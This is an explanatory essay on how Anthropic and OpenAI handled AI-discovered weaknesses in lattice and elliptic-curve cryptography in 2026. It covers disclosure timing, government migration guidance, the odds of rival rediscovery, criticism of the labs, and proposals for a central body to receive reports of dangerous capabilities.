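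Anthropic may have postponed publication during this time. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, said the company first planned to publish on 25 November, then on 27 November because of Thanksgiving, and finally on 30 November. He said the leaks happened because there were too many reviewers and they used ordinary workplace chat. His account comes from Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of an interview. Neither CIRG's statement nor Otto's report mentions a change of date, so the postponement is plausible but unconfirmed.

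Anthropic might have calmed people sooner with a short public notice that it would publish a theoretical result with no practical consequences. It would have had to word the notice carefully, because it reportedly already knew of a different weakness that did affect cryptography in everyday use.

### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography currently in use. The agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the affected systems. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

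The NSA also published instructions, mainly for classified and military networks and their contractors. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, and Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, describe the main steps:

- List every place where the organisation uses public-key cryptography, the kind that lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret.
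- Find and remove methods that the government has not approved.
- Identify equipment that nobody can update, and decide what to do about it first.
- Move secure web connections to a recent version of the standard, with approved settings.
- Where an upgrade is not yet possible, consider a larger version of an established method, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also called on organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but recommended a measured approach for most users. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the US announcement the same day.

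In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are restricting access to the findings and withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when.

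The name of the affected system did not stay secret for long. By 3 December Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, had inferred from the NSA's instructions that the most common elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web browsing, messaging, banking apps and cryptocurrency wallets. On 7 December the New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography. Officials could hardly have prevented the guess, because advice on what to replace also shows which systems are in doubt. They can still keep secret the method an attacker would need.

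### Why mathematics is hard to patch

A weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic method affects every program that uses the method, even those without mistakes, and the only complete remedy is to replace the method. Most software flaws, by contrast, are mistakes in one program, which the maker can correct without changing what the program does.

Replacing a cryptographic method is slow because both ends of a connection have to support the new one. A bank cannot drop the old method until its customers' phones, its card machines and its suppliers' systems can all use the new one. Some equipment has the old method built into its hardware. Many organisations do not know all the places where they use cryptography, so the NSA's first step is an inventory.

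Even fully replacing an encryption method does not protect messages already sent with it. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Someone who recorded a conversation in 2025 could use a method published in 2030 to decrypt it, even if both phones had been updated since.

| Organisation | Planned completion |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
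| Google | 2029 |
| US agencies' most important systems | 2030 for agreeing on keys, 2031 for digital signatures |
| US agencies' remaining systems | 2035 |

The US government dates come from Matishak and Martin. Otto instead reports that an executive order moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030.

None of these dates would fit a 90-day deadline. If Anthropic had found the weakness on 1 October 2026, for example, the deadline would pass on 30 December, months before the company expects to finish protecting itself. A publication deadline also works best for putting pressure on one slow maker. Here it would harm millions of organisations that cannot move that fast, and their customers.

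Having no deadline is also risky, because organisations postpone expensive work when nothing forces them to do it. Government agencies must replace their systems by set dates, but these dates do not bind most private companies. The joint statement gives no date or condition for publishing the methods. A condition, such as a certain share of web traffic using post-quantum systems, might be more useful than a date.

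### When rivals find the same thing

Withholding a method protects people only until somebody else finds it. Anthropic and OpenAI reached the same result three times in about two months.

| Result | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Found the central algorithm on 16 October | Published on 26 October |
| Proof that VP ≠ VNP | Published on 23 November | Published just after Anthropic |
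| Weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography | Reportedly knew by October | Reportedly replicated it in November |

The first two are famous questions about how much work a computation needs. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, must grow exponentially with its size. Anthropic gives the date of its discovery in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart to the question of whether P equals NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described the two companies' proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

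The first case is the clearest sign of independent discovery. Anthropic's model found its algorithm ten days before OpenAI published, so it cannot have learned from the publication. The third case is less clear, because the accounts differ. The companies say they found the weaknesses separately, but *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises the New York Times report as saying that OpenAI replicated a weakness Anthropic already knew about. If OpenAI's researchers had heard there was something to find, they would have known where to point their model. Rumours would then be more dangerous, since even a vague one could help the next laboratory.

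Commey's method of adding up rates of discovery shows how quickly secrecy could fail. Suppose four other laboratories or state agencies would each take a year on average to find the weakness independently. Their combined rate is 4 per year, so the chance that at least one succeeds within nine months is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. If only one could find it, and needed three years on average, the chance would be 22%. Nobody outside these organisations knows which case is closer to the truth. Even in the second case, the chance rises to 63% after three years, and most US agencies have longer than that to finish.

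These two companies are probably ahead of everyone else, which supports the slower estimate. But in June, intelligence and cyber security agencies from the United States and its closest partners expected the hacking abilities that companies were withholding to become widely available within the year. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in a joint statement reported by CyberScoop. A hostile state that found the weakness would also have good reason to keep quiet, so defenders might not know that someone else had found it.

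Publishing pure mathematics can also help attackers indirectly. CIRG notes that within five weeks of OpenAI publishing its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers had used it to develop slightly faster attacks on structured lattices. These attacks are separate from Anthropic's. A rule that withheld only papers about cryptography would still have allowed the disproof to be published, because its main subject was the limits of computation.

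For these reasons, secrecy is most useful to organisations that can replace their systems within months. If the secrecy lasts until mid-2027, Anthropic and OpenAI will have protected themselves, along with any customers and suppliers that moved equally fast. A hospital or small bank that waits until 2030 to replace its systems should plan as if the method will be known by then.

### Criticism, and the replies

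Some critics thought the companies had created the problem. The AI commentator Graham Lovelace asked why they had tried to break secure systems at all, and complained that governments, banks and the public now had to deal with the consequences. Anthropic and OpenAI replied that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive attempts to break them, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

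The companies' reply is convincing about the research, because the weakness existed before they looked, but it is less complete about the models. A company that builds a model able to find such weaknesses, and sells access to a version of it, adds to the danger it warns about. The two companies partly acknowledge this by strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

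Other critics suspected commercial motives. A report that a company's model has shaken the foundations of cryptography is good advertising, and Anthropic had first sold shares to the public that same month. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, describes wider doubts about whether the company's safeguards also protect it from competitors. Firms that sell replacement systems also gain from alarm. But Anthropic said plainly that its lattice results had no practical consequences, and the most frightening claims came from people who had not seen the results. The official warning of 2 December is harder to explain as advertising, since the agencies did not name the companies or the systems.

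Vegter (2026), in *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is*, considers the scare overblown and worries more about the NSA's efforts to control cryptography research. The NSA protects American systems, but unlike most software makers, it also breaks into foreign ones. If it is told first, it could use an unpublished weakness while everyone else waits. Companies and individuals outside the United States have to trust that it will put their protection first.

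Cryptographers disagree about how badly AI could weaken cryptography. In *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) responded in October to pessimistic posts by his colleague Matthew Green about AI's potential to outperform people at breaking ciphers. Schneier was more hopeful because designers usually build in a large margin of safety. He repeated the point after the December warnings in *AI's Cryptography Breakthroughs Present a Danger—and an Opportunity* (2026), writing that such advances happen all the time and that designers plan for them. A margin of safety helps against gradual progress, but it may not be enough if a model finds a much better approach, as happened with HAWK.

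Outsiders cannot yet settle the question because they cannot examine the withheld findings. On 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, the companies confirmed that they had found real weaknesses but did not show how serious the weaknesses were. Cryptography offers a partial solution, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. A company might use one to show that its method works at a stated cost. The proof would convince engineers who doubt the warning, but it would also show rivals that the search is worth the expense.

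### Reporting dangerous capabilities to a central body

Anthropic and OpenAI chose for themselves whom to tell. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien and colleagues proposed a standing system for such cases in the United States. AI developers and others who found evidence of dual-use capabilities, which can serve both harmful and protective purposes, would send it to a central coordinator through compulsory or voluntary reports. The coordinator would pass the important reports to the agencies and companies able to analyse the danger and respond.

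Under the proposal, people would report what a model can do, such as finding many flaws of the same kind, whereas ordinary coordinated disclosure covers a single software flaw that can be fixed. Fixing one flaw doesn't remove the model's ability to find others, so the coordinator would have to warn whole industries before comparable models become common.

A coordinator could also compare reports from different laboratories. If two report the same weakness a month apart, a third may be close to finding it, and the coordinator can bring the public warning forward. A laboratory that knows only about its own discovery might assume that others are years behind. The US government was able to make this comparison in 2026 because both companies reported to it, but its estimate would have been wrong if a third laboratory had kept the same discovery to itself. This is a strong argument for making such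 reports compulsory.

A coordinator that holds several companies' most dangerous findings is also an attractive target, because a thief could steal them all at once. The coordinator could reduce this risk by collecting only what it needs to judge urgency, such as the affected system and the resources an attack would require, and leaving the method with the finder. Reviewers would then have less evidence to check the finder's claims.

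CIRG could take on part of this work for cryptography. Drake says its organisers hope to make it an independent non-profit. A group of academics could reassure foreign users who distrust the NSA, and could judge a mathematical result better than most officials. But it cannot require companies to report anything, and its first case leaked within two weeks. It would need a smaller circle of reviewers and more secure communications before a company could safely show it a working attack on a system people still use.
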